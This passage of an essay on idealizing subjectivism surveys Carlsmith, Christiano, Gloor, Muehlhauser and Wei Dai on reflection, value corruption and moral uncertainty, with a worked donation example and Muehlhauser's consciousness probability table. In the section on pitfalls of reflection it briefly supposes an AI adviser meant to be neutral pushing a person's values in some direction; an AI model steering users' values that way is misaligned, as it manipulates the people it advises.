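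This is a good answer for people who are wrong about what an option is like, but not for Harriet, who may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and want it anyway. The ice-cream tester also knows that the test is meant to find the flavor the person enjoys most, whereas Mary is partly unsure whether enjoyment is what counts. Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

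### Telling insight from corruption

Nearly every version of idealizing subjectivism gives the idealized self full information. Carlsmith thinks that anything with full information would be more like a god than like the well-read version of themselves that people tend to picture. He imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which light ricochets in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether the thing being computed is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

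Carlsmith then supposes that he can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure that produced Galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with a paperclip maximizer if someone rewired him into one, so he can't tell from his future agreement whether he would have learned something or lost his way. One reader said they would trust a wiser version of themselves within the range of minds that human evolution has produced, but would expect things to go wrong outside that range.

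The problem also comes up with ordinary influences. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and an altruist learns that it would convert them too. Or suppose people who use a machine that produces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good, because the machine rewards their brains so strongly. Food, travel and love also work through rewards, so it isn't obvious that the machine's users are addicts rather than people who have found out how good an experience can be. A full education would seem to include both the novel and the machine.

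Carlsmith considers one possible test, which is to distrust any influence that would have worked regardless of its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, his convincing you of egoism doesn't count in egoism's favor. But the test would also have people distrust their attachment to their hometown, since they would have become attached to any town they grew up in, and few of them regard this as brainwashing. Nor would the test flag the influence of a novel, which may work only because of its content.

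### Where the standard could come from

A procedure that did not depend on anyone's attitudes would settle these cases without begging the question, and Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising one. Someone who knows everything has no reason to wait for new information before deciding. If no values are independent of anyone's attitudes, nothing else in the world could help them decide. Carlsmith finds this argument appealing but has several worries about it. Some people care little for the truth and would choose to deceive themselves permanently if they could, so it is unclear why the whole truth should have authority over them. It is also strange to ask what an ant would value if it knew everything. We could perhaps build a vast mind starting from an ant, but few people would consult it about what is good for the ant, and Carlsmith asks what makes humans different.

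The order of learning may matter too. Carlsmith points out that in ordinary life someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and end up living in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. More idealized lives may depend on similar accidents. For some experiences, no order would work. Sobel had argued earlier that nobody could get an accurate impression of all their possible first kisses, because after one, the next can't be like a first kiss.

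A simpler problem comes from Hume's view, which subjectivists of Carlsmith's kind accept, that people can learn from the facts how to achieve their ends but not which ends to have. If the facts Mary knows now can't settle whether she should care about other people, it is hard to see why the rest of the facts would. She would still have to weigh her conflicting intuitions, and there are many ways to do it. One is to give more weight to simple principles, but a subjectivist can't justify this by pointing to the success of simple theories in physics. Simplicity is a virtue in physics because, let us suppose, the truth there is often simple, and subjectivists don't believe in an independent moral truth that could be simple or complicated. Muehlhauser's thousands of copies would have the same problem, because they would need rules for debating and voting, and the facts don't determine which rules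 are best.

Mary could instead use whichever procedure she favors. This fits Yudkowsky's view that she is already running a computation that works out her values and is unsure of its output. But Carlsmith notes that few people have an explicit plan for working out their values. Mary would do something definite in any fully described situation, yet if the procedure she would choose depends on the weather, her breakfast and which books she read first, it takes a lot of interpretation to say that one of these choices follows her plan and the others are noise. She might also be torn between procedures, and telling her to resolve this in the best way doesn't help, because she would first have to decide which way is best.

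Even if Mary's opinions about procedures were definite, it would be odd to give them so much authority. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, and she also wants not to have that desire. Carlsmith asks why the second desire should win just because it is about the first. Using actual attitudes as the standard would also make Mary infallible about procedures. Suppose she endorses a method of reflection and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about her friends. She could reasonably take this as evidence against the method, but if her endorsement sets the standard, she has to give up her friends.

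Saying that Mary should use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized is circular until we specify how to idealize her for that choice. Requiring only that anyone who went through a procedure would endorse it is much too weak. If someone brainwashes Mary into wanting paperclips, she will probably endorse the brainwashing, since it led her to pursue paperclips.

Carlsmith also tries to stop the regress at a definite point. For example, his values might be whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with each step approved by another ten copies who have thought about it for just as long. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or a further layer of checks. In practice, people have to stop somewhere, and they can sensibly defer to a process that is merely better than their present judgment. But the output of this process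 is supposed to make something valuable, and wherever he stops, it seems that a longer process might have caught a mistake.

### Convergence, tolerance and small steps

These difficulties would matter much less if all the reasonable procedures gave the same result. Carlsmith allows that they might, since perhaps anyone who really understood the options would end up with much the same values, whatever order they learned things in. But this is an untested hope about how human minds develop. When asked for a guess, he said he expected individual people's conclusions to be fairly sensitive to where they started.

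He thinks the view might also hold without convergence. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes, and a person's idealized values might be vague in the same way. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can say these would be mistakes for him even if those selves disagree about a lot else.

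If idealized versions of Mary vote on where her money should go, the result can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose there are three of them. One ranks malaria first, then hens, then art. Another ranks hens first, then art, then malaria, and the last ranks art first, then malaria, then hens. Malaria beats hens, hens beat art, and art beats malaria, each by two votes to one. If they vote on malaria and hens first and then put the winner against art, the money goes to art. If they start with hens and art, it goes to malaria. But if all three rank torturing cats last, any sensible rule will reject it.

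So tolerance gives Mary some answers, mostly about things she wasn't seriously considering. It doesn't help much with her original question, because her plausible idealized selves split between caring about everyone and caring only about herself. That split affects most of what she does, so it is unlike the borderline cases we can usually ignore.

In reply to Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more gradual approach. He agreed that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't work as a definition of goodness, but thought it a useful heuristic for people who are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with each other to think clearly. They can take what he called "little baby steps", with the people at each stage approving the next step. They might begin by removing the risk of extinction, and let the people who live in that safer world decide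 how to continue. In earlier work on a related problem, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

This avoids the problem with brainwashing, because the actual Mary has to approve the first step, and she wouldn't agree to become a paperclip maximizer. But approval of each step doesn't guarantee approval of where the steps lead, a difficulty Ord had raised with Yudkowsky. There may also be more than one acceptable first step. If Mary would be happy to begin with either a year alone or a year among friends, she might end up with different values depending on which she chose.

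Christiano said the heuristic quickly loses its value once people have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems and then face hard questions about which idealizations are best. He also admitted that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, since a person has conflicting desires and different steps can strengthen different ones. This is easier to see in a group, where an early change can permanently shift the balance of power. The approach is good advice about whom to trust next, but it doesn't explain what would make the final answer right.

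### Advisers instead of a judge

Carlsmith thinks part of the trouble is that people treat their idealized values the way a robust realist treats moral facts, as an external standard that every choice should try to match. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, he calls this attitude passive. It can go wrong even for someone with full information. Suppose that what you should do is whatever you would do if you knew everything, and that you now know everything. To find out what you should do, you try to predict what you would do, but that depends on what you should do, because you would try to do what you should. You can still choose, and whatever you choose will be right, but you can't find out what to choose by predicting it. Carlsmith notes that a version based on desires can escape this loop, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them.

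Carlsmith prefers an active view, on which people partly create their values by choosing. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that his friend doesn't have to accept that self's authority. If the friend would become a Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide what to do about it. But on Yudkowsky's account, the friend could be the one who is wrong, rather than his idealized self.

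Carlsmith still finds idealized selves useful. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can leave his body, go anywhere in space and time, and replay events with the details changed. Other people's lives are vivid to it even when he has forgotten them, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts the ghost more because it isn't much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind.

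Carlsmith then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, talk to anyone who has lived or could live, experiment on its own mind under the supervision of other copies, and eventually build a civilization. If he tries to define his values as whatever this civilization concludes, all the earlier problems return, because similar civilizations might diverge and he can't say which one counts. If he treats the ghosts as advisers, he can defer to them heavily at first and less as they become harder to understand. He thinks that at some point, asking whether they have gone wrong stops being an attempt to discover something, and he has to decide how far to follow them.

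One reader doubted that anyone is free to choose among ghosts, since the chooser is also a product of accident and different ways of consulting the ghosts will lead to different decisions. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't meant the ghosts to remove this divergence. He was distinguishing taking responsibility for the decision from looking for the set of ghosts that already defines the right answer.

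It is unclear whether such a choice is arbitrary. If Mary's other values already favor caring about everyone, she is following those values and creating very little. If they don't, it is hard to see how her choice is better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer, but he thinks creative choices differ from the case of Buridan's ass, a donkey with no reason to prefer either of two identical bales of hay, because people making creative choices are not indifferent.

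An extra handful of hay would settle the donkey's choice, but an extra hundred dollars a year would rarely settle someone's choice between medicine and music. So the two careers aren't simply tied, and there can be serious reasons for each. Mary may likewise have serious reasons for whichever option she chooses, and to that extent her choice isn't arbitrary. But this doesn't explain why she should act on one set of reasons and not the other.

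Carlsmith concedes that these choices may be arbitrary. He also says that if he had to choose between the puppies and Galaxy Joe's world, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake. Some of that worry could be about facts he hasn't learned, such as what the machines are computing. If he would still worry after learning all of them, then either the worry is misplaced or he could be wrong about something that his choice doesn't determine.

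## Deciding under uncertainty about one's idealized values

Someone deciding where to donate has Carlsmith's problem on a smaller scale. They have to act before they know what they would value on reflection, and there may be nothing definite to know. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts on moral anti-realism, proposes separating the kinds of doubt such a person can have. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), he suggests replacing "moral uncertainty" with three more precise ideas: uncertainty about one's idealized values, under-defined values, and uncertainty about whether realism is true.

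A person's values are under-defined if all the facts about that person don't determine a single set of values as theirs. They might finish reflecting and still feel undecided, or they might have reached different firm views if they had reflected slightly differently. More thought can reduce uncertainty about idealized values, but if the values are under-defined, it can only reveal that they are, and the person then has to choose or do without an answer. Gloor doesn't think having under-defined values is always bad, since people can knowingly accept it. He worries about people who end up with under-defined values by accident, such as someone who waits for the moral truth to become clear and would have reasoned differently if they had known it never would.

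### Whether a confident realist can be morally uncertain

Gloor includes doubt about realism because he thinks every morally uncertain person should have some. By realism he means either roughly robust realism or a weaker view, which holds only that careful, well-informed thinkers would converge on the same answers, even to contested questions such as whether it is good to create more happy people. Both kinds imply a moral reality that doesn't depend on who is speaking. A morally uncertain person has at best a blurry view of that reality, and Gloor asks how they can be confident that it exists.

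A realist could answer that some moral truths are obvious, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor accepts the obvious truths but doesn't think they show that the contested questions have answers. A realist could also answer that a blurry view can be enough. If you see something big and grey behind the bushes, you can be sure it is an animal without knowing whether it is a hippo or a rhino. Gloor replies that moral philosophy lacks the agreed methods of chemistry and mathematics, so there may be no definite answer behind the blurry view.

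In 2025 a critic offered a harder case, arguing that we can be confident there is a fact about how life on Earth began even if we never discover it. Gloor answered that we at least know what finding out would involve, since aliens could have run experiments here 3.8 billion years ago. With robust moral facts, he thinks, even a perfectly placed observer would still have to ask whether they had got those facts right.

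This is a fair point about robust realism, but it doesn't rule out confidence in the weaker kind. Someone could have good evidence that careful thinkers converge, say because most of their past disagreements ended in agreement, without knowing what they will conclude about hens. Gloor doubts that the evidence is nearly that good, and given how long philosophers have disagreed about well-being and population, he is probably right. But then confident realism is hard to hold because the evidence for convergence is poor, not because we are uncertain about particular moral questions.

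### A constructed example

To see how under-defined values affect a decision, suppose Nadia can make either gift A, which helps animals, or gift B, which helps people. Gift A is worth 100 if, on reflection, she would count animals fully, and 5 if she would hardly count them. Gift B is worth 20 either way. Her credence is 0.4 in the first possibility and 0.6 in the second.

Gift A then has an expected value of 43 (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 5), compared with 20 for gift B. Nadia should choose A, even though she thinks her idealized self would probably prefer B.

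Suppose she could learn her idealized self's verdict before giving. She would choose A if the verdict favoured animals and B if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20, or 52. Learning the verdict is therefore worth 52 − 43, or 9. This gain comes entirely from the 0.6 chance that she would switch to B and gain 15. Real reflection gives only a hint of the verdict, so it is worth less than 9, and it takes time. Gloor says that reflecting is worthwhile when the clarity it brings outweighs what is lost by acting later. If waiting made both gifts do 20% less good, even a certain verdict wouldn't be worth the wait, because 0.8 × 52 is 41.6, less than the 43 she could expect by giving now.

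Suppose Nadia now thinks that her values may be under-defined. Her credence is 0.3 that she would count animals fully, 0.5 that she would hardly count them, and 0.2 that nothing about her settles it. To score the gifts in the under-defined case, she has to decide how to weigh the two verdicts. If she weighs them equally, A is worth 52.5 in that case. Its overall score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 52.5, which is still 43. If reflection would tell her which case she is in, she can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 52.5, or 50.5. Reflection is now worth only 7.5, because it is less likely to move her to B.

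The equal weighting is a decision, not an estimate. Nadia's credence of 0.5 is about what reflection would lead her to think, so it can be too high or too low. The equal weights aren't about anything she could discover, since by assumption nothing about her favours either verdict. Gloor makes a similar point about people who respond to indecision by giving several moral views seats in an imaginary parliament. He says that in this situation the parliament is an ad hoc way of coping and doesn't represent any factual uncertainty. Nadia's weighting happens not to affect which gift she should make now, since A would score 33.5 even if she gave the pro-animal verdict no weight in the under-defined case.

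The example also assumes that the two verdicts share a scale, and its conclusion depends on this. The verdicts might fix only ratios, with A five times as good as B on one and a quarter as good on the other. The example holds B at 20 under both. Nadia could instead hold A at 100 under both, which makes B worth 20 if she would count animals fully and 400 if she would hardly count them. With her original credences, A then scores 100 and B scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 400, or 248, so she should give to people. Holding B fixed is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from Nadia's credences about her idealized values, though it is natural for someone who is sure how much people matter and unsure only about animals.

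### Muehlhauser's guesses about animals

Muehlhauser wrote his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* to help the Open Philanthropy Project, since renamed Coefficient Giving, decide which beings its grants should try to help. A moral patient is a being that merits moral concern, and he examined subjective experience as a common criterion for being one. Because he treats moral judgments as forecasts of his idealized values, he was asking which beings he would care about after the long procedure with many copies of himself.

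Muehlhauser could only approximate that forecast, partly by testing his intuitions on cases. In one, he injures his ankle during a game and doesn't notice for five seconds, though a video would probably show him favouring it. He doesn't think he cares about whatever happened in him during those seconds. If a fish only ever responds to injury in that way, he isn't sure he cares about what happens in the fish either. He also considered the philosopher Peter Carruthers's imaginary man Phenumb, who pursues goals and can discuss them but feels nothing when he succeeds or fails. Muehlhauser's initial intuition was that Phenumb merits moral concern. After more thought, he leaned towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness isn't enough to merit it if Phenumb has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences of any kind.

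He ended with these probabilities for normal adults of several species and for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that faced Lee Sedol in 2016:

| | Conscious | Conscious in a way he morally cares about |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | <5% | <5% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
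| Humans | >99% | >99% |

The right-hand figures combine Muehlhauser's doubt about animals with doubt about his own values. They are mostly higher because he suspected that he would turn out to care about a slightly wider range of processes than the ordinary notion of consciousness covers. He called the probabilities "made-up" and was "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on them. He recorded his guesses several times, and they changed very little between July and October 2016. This is some evidence that his opinion was settled, but it doesn't show that it was accurate.

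Muehlhauser's work affected grants anyway. He had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line among animals, for example between those with a cortex and those without, but found none. That left little basis for treating chickens and fish very differently. People also kill many more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap, so Open Philanthropy began to look into fish welfare. Muehlhauser said in a question-and-answer session on 28 June 2017, *AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness and moral patienthood*, that a colleague had since recommended more than $1 million in grants for this work.

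Besides the probability that an animal matters, Nadia needed to know how much it would matter, which Muehlhauser calls its moral weight. He put that question off and warned that the answer could undermine the case for fish. He also suspected that crabs and flies, if conscious, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals. A donor who knows only that there is a 20% chance that crabs matter therefore can't decide whether to help crabs or cows.

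One reader asked why a foundation should base its grants on an employee's personal preferences. Muehlhauser answered that his colleagues disagreed with some of his intuitions and weren't relying on them alone. He expects idealization to bring people's values somewhat closer together, but not to give all his readers the same values. His forecast of his own idealized values is therefore limited evidence about what anyone else should fund.

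### When to stop reflecting

Muehlhauser finished with a long list of things he would have liked to look into. Everyone has to stop investigating at some point, and Gloor describes two strategies for deciding when. The open-minded strategy is to learn as much as possible and put off forming convictions, and the conservative strategy is to guard the convictions one already has while thinking about other questions. Most people fall between the two, and Gloor thinks either extreme would be a mistake for nearly everyone.

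An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually, or it would never produce an answer. If realism were true, the right time to make that change would be when a person could see the correct answer. But Gloor agrees with Carlsmith that people partly create their values, so he doesn't think there is one right time for everyone.

He also denies that waiting is neutral, because someone has to decide how the reflection will go, including whether to do it alone or with others. In Gloor's favourite imagined setting, the outside world is paused, so there are no factory farms to shut down and nobody to lift out of poverty. Someone who would have devoted their life to an urgent problem might form quite different values there. A person can reasonably have more confidence in their conviction that suffering matters than in their ability to make all these choices well.

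Reflection could also go wrong in ways that nearly everyone would regret. A person who meant to compare a few kinds of pleasure might spend centuries in simulations and forget why they had started. They might find the situation so strange that they lock in some values just to be finished. An AI adviser meant to be neutral might still push them in some direction, and an attacker might simulate the whole process to find ways of influencing the result. Gloor also worries about influences like Carlsmith's bliss machine, which can change people's values while feeling like a moral discovery. He isn't sure how much weight to give these pitfalls, which he grants careful people could in theory avoid. If people distrust long reflection because humans are fallible, they should also distrust their current convictions.

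Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who has often warned that reflection can go astray, still thinks it is better to wait. In a comment on Gloor's post, Dai asked how it could be safe to form moral convictions while so confused about matters like consciousness, and what, other than a dangerous refusal to listen, would stop a persuasive argument from overturning them later. Gloor answered that having convictions doesn't require refusing to listen, because he defines a conviction as a view that someone is very confident of keeping and doesn't want to lose for bad reasons. He agreed to wait on consciousness, but he thinks other questions are urgent and don't depend on future discoveries. His clearest example is the choice that troubles Mary, between living for oneself and living for others, because she will be acting on some answer to it however long she reflects.

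Gloor and Dai returned to the subject in October and November 2025, in comments on a LessWrong post called *Reminder*. Gloor argued that reasoning never finishes unless one takes something for granted. Dai replied that future tools would let people ask what they would conclude if they adopted certain assumptions and thought for a hundred years, and that it would be better to choose the assumptions after seeing the answers. Dai also asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to lock in their basic assumptions and, if not, why Gloor didn't wait a thousand years himself.

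Gloor answered that if Dai were far more intelligent, he might see more considerations and feel just as lost. He added that waiting has drawbacks. He thought he would have been less motivated and had fewer useful ideas if he had not been sure he wanted to reduce suffering.

Dai's question about the past is hard to answer because someone who fixed their moral assumptions a thousand years ago would probably have fixed some terrible ones. But that person still had to decide how to treat their neighbours, and acting doesn't require fixing one's assumptions. Nadia gives to animals although she thinks she would probably come to prefer the other gift. For small or reversible decisions like hers, Dai and Gloor could both act on their best guess and keep listening to arguments. Dai's case is strongest for decisions that would bind everyone who comes later. Gloor's experience suggests that convictions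 help people work hard, but this is no reason to think the convictions are right.

### Doubt about realism

Some people doubt realism but act as though it were true, because they think their choices would matter less otherwise. Gloor calls this wagering on realism. He thinks the wager on robust realism begs the question, but he takes the wager on weaker realism more seriously. If careful thinkers would converge on an answer, staying open-minded for a long time gives a person the best chance of finding it.

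Gloor argues that the force of this wager depends on what someone already values. He compares coherent moral outlooks to mountains. If realism is true, there is only one, though fog may hide it; otherwise there are several. Someone who sees several and feels drawn to none loses nothing by looking again. Someone already committed to one would be giving up something they care about, and they would care about it no differently if everyone else agreed with them. Gloor compares this person to a runner who trains for marathons while knowing that others reasonably think of fitness as sprinting. This is convincing for people who care directly about, say, relieving suffering. But many morally uncertain people also want not to be mistaken about morality, and they have more to gain from looking again.

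A simpler argument for reflection doesn't depend on the wager. If there are independent moral facts and reflection can detect them, people should reflect to find them. If reflection can't detect them, people have no better method anyway. And if idealized values are the standard, reflection is how people learn what those values are. Gloor uses a version of this argument, and Carlsmith used to find it attractive.

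Dai suggested in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that idealizing subjectivism might be an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people work out what morality really is. Dai compared it with the view that what you should believe about mathematics and science is whatever an idealized version of you would believe. Few people find that view attractive now that better accounts are available, but it might have been useful when everyone was more confused.

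Carlsmith replied that he had once thought of idealizing subjectivism in this way and still had some sympathy for the idea. He stopped relying on it partly because metaethical questions kept affecting his views on other moral and philosophical questions, so it seemed important to be clear about which metaethical view was most likely. He had also come to doubt that "just do your idealization procedure" was a well-defined instruction.

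Dai's questions about status illustrate this second doubt. People use morality partly to signal to each other, and Dai asked what Carlsmith's imaginary ghost would do with the desire for status. Carlsmith expected the ghost to start out valuing status as much as he does, then care less about his standing as it looked at the world as a whole. Dai saw no reason to imagine an idealized self that way unless it was a fact that one ought to. So Dai and Carlsmith could agree that reflection is the best policy on every metaethical view and still not know whether the person reflecting should keep the desire for status.

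They also disagreed about how likely robust realism is. Carlsmith thinks that realists have basically no answer when asked why our moral beliefs would match facts that lie outside the natural world. Dai counts this as only weak evidence against realism, because there may be an answer that humans aren't yet smart enough to find. For Nadia, this disagreement matters more for how long to think than for where to give. If there are independent facts about how much animals matter, and reflection can detect them, her question is more likely to have an answer. More credence in realism would therefore move the value of learning the verdict from 7.5 back towards 9. As long as she holds gift B fixed at 20, gift A is still the better choice today.
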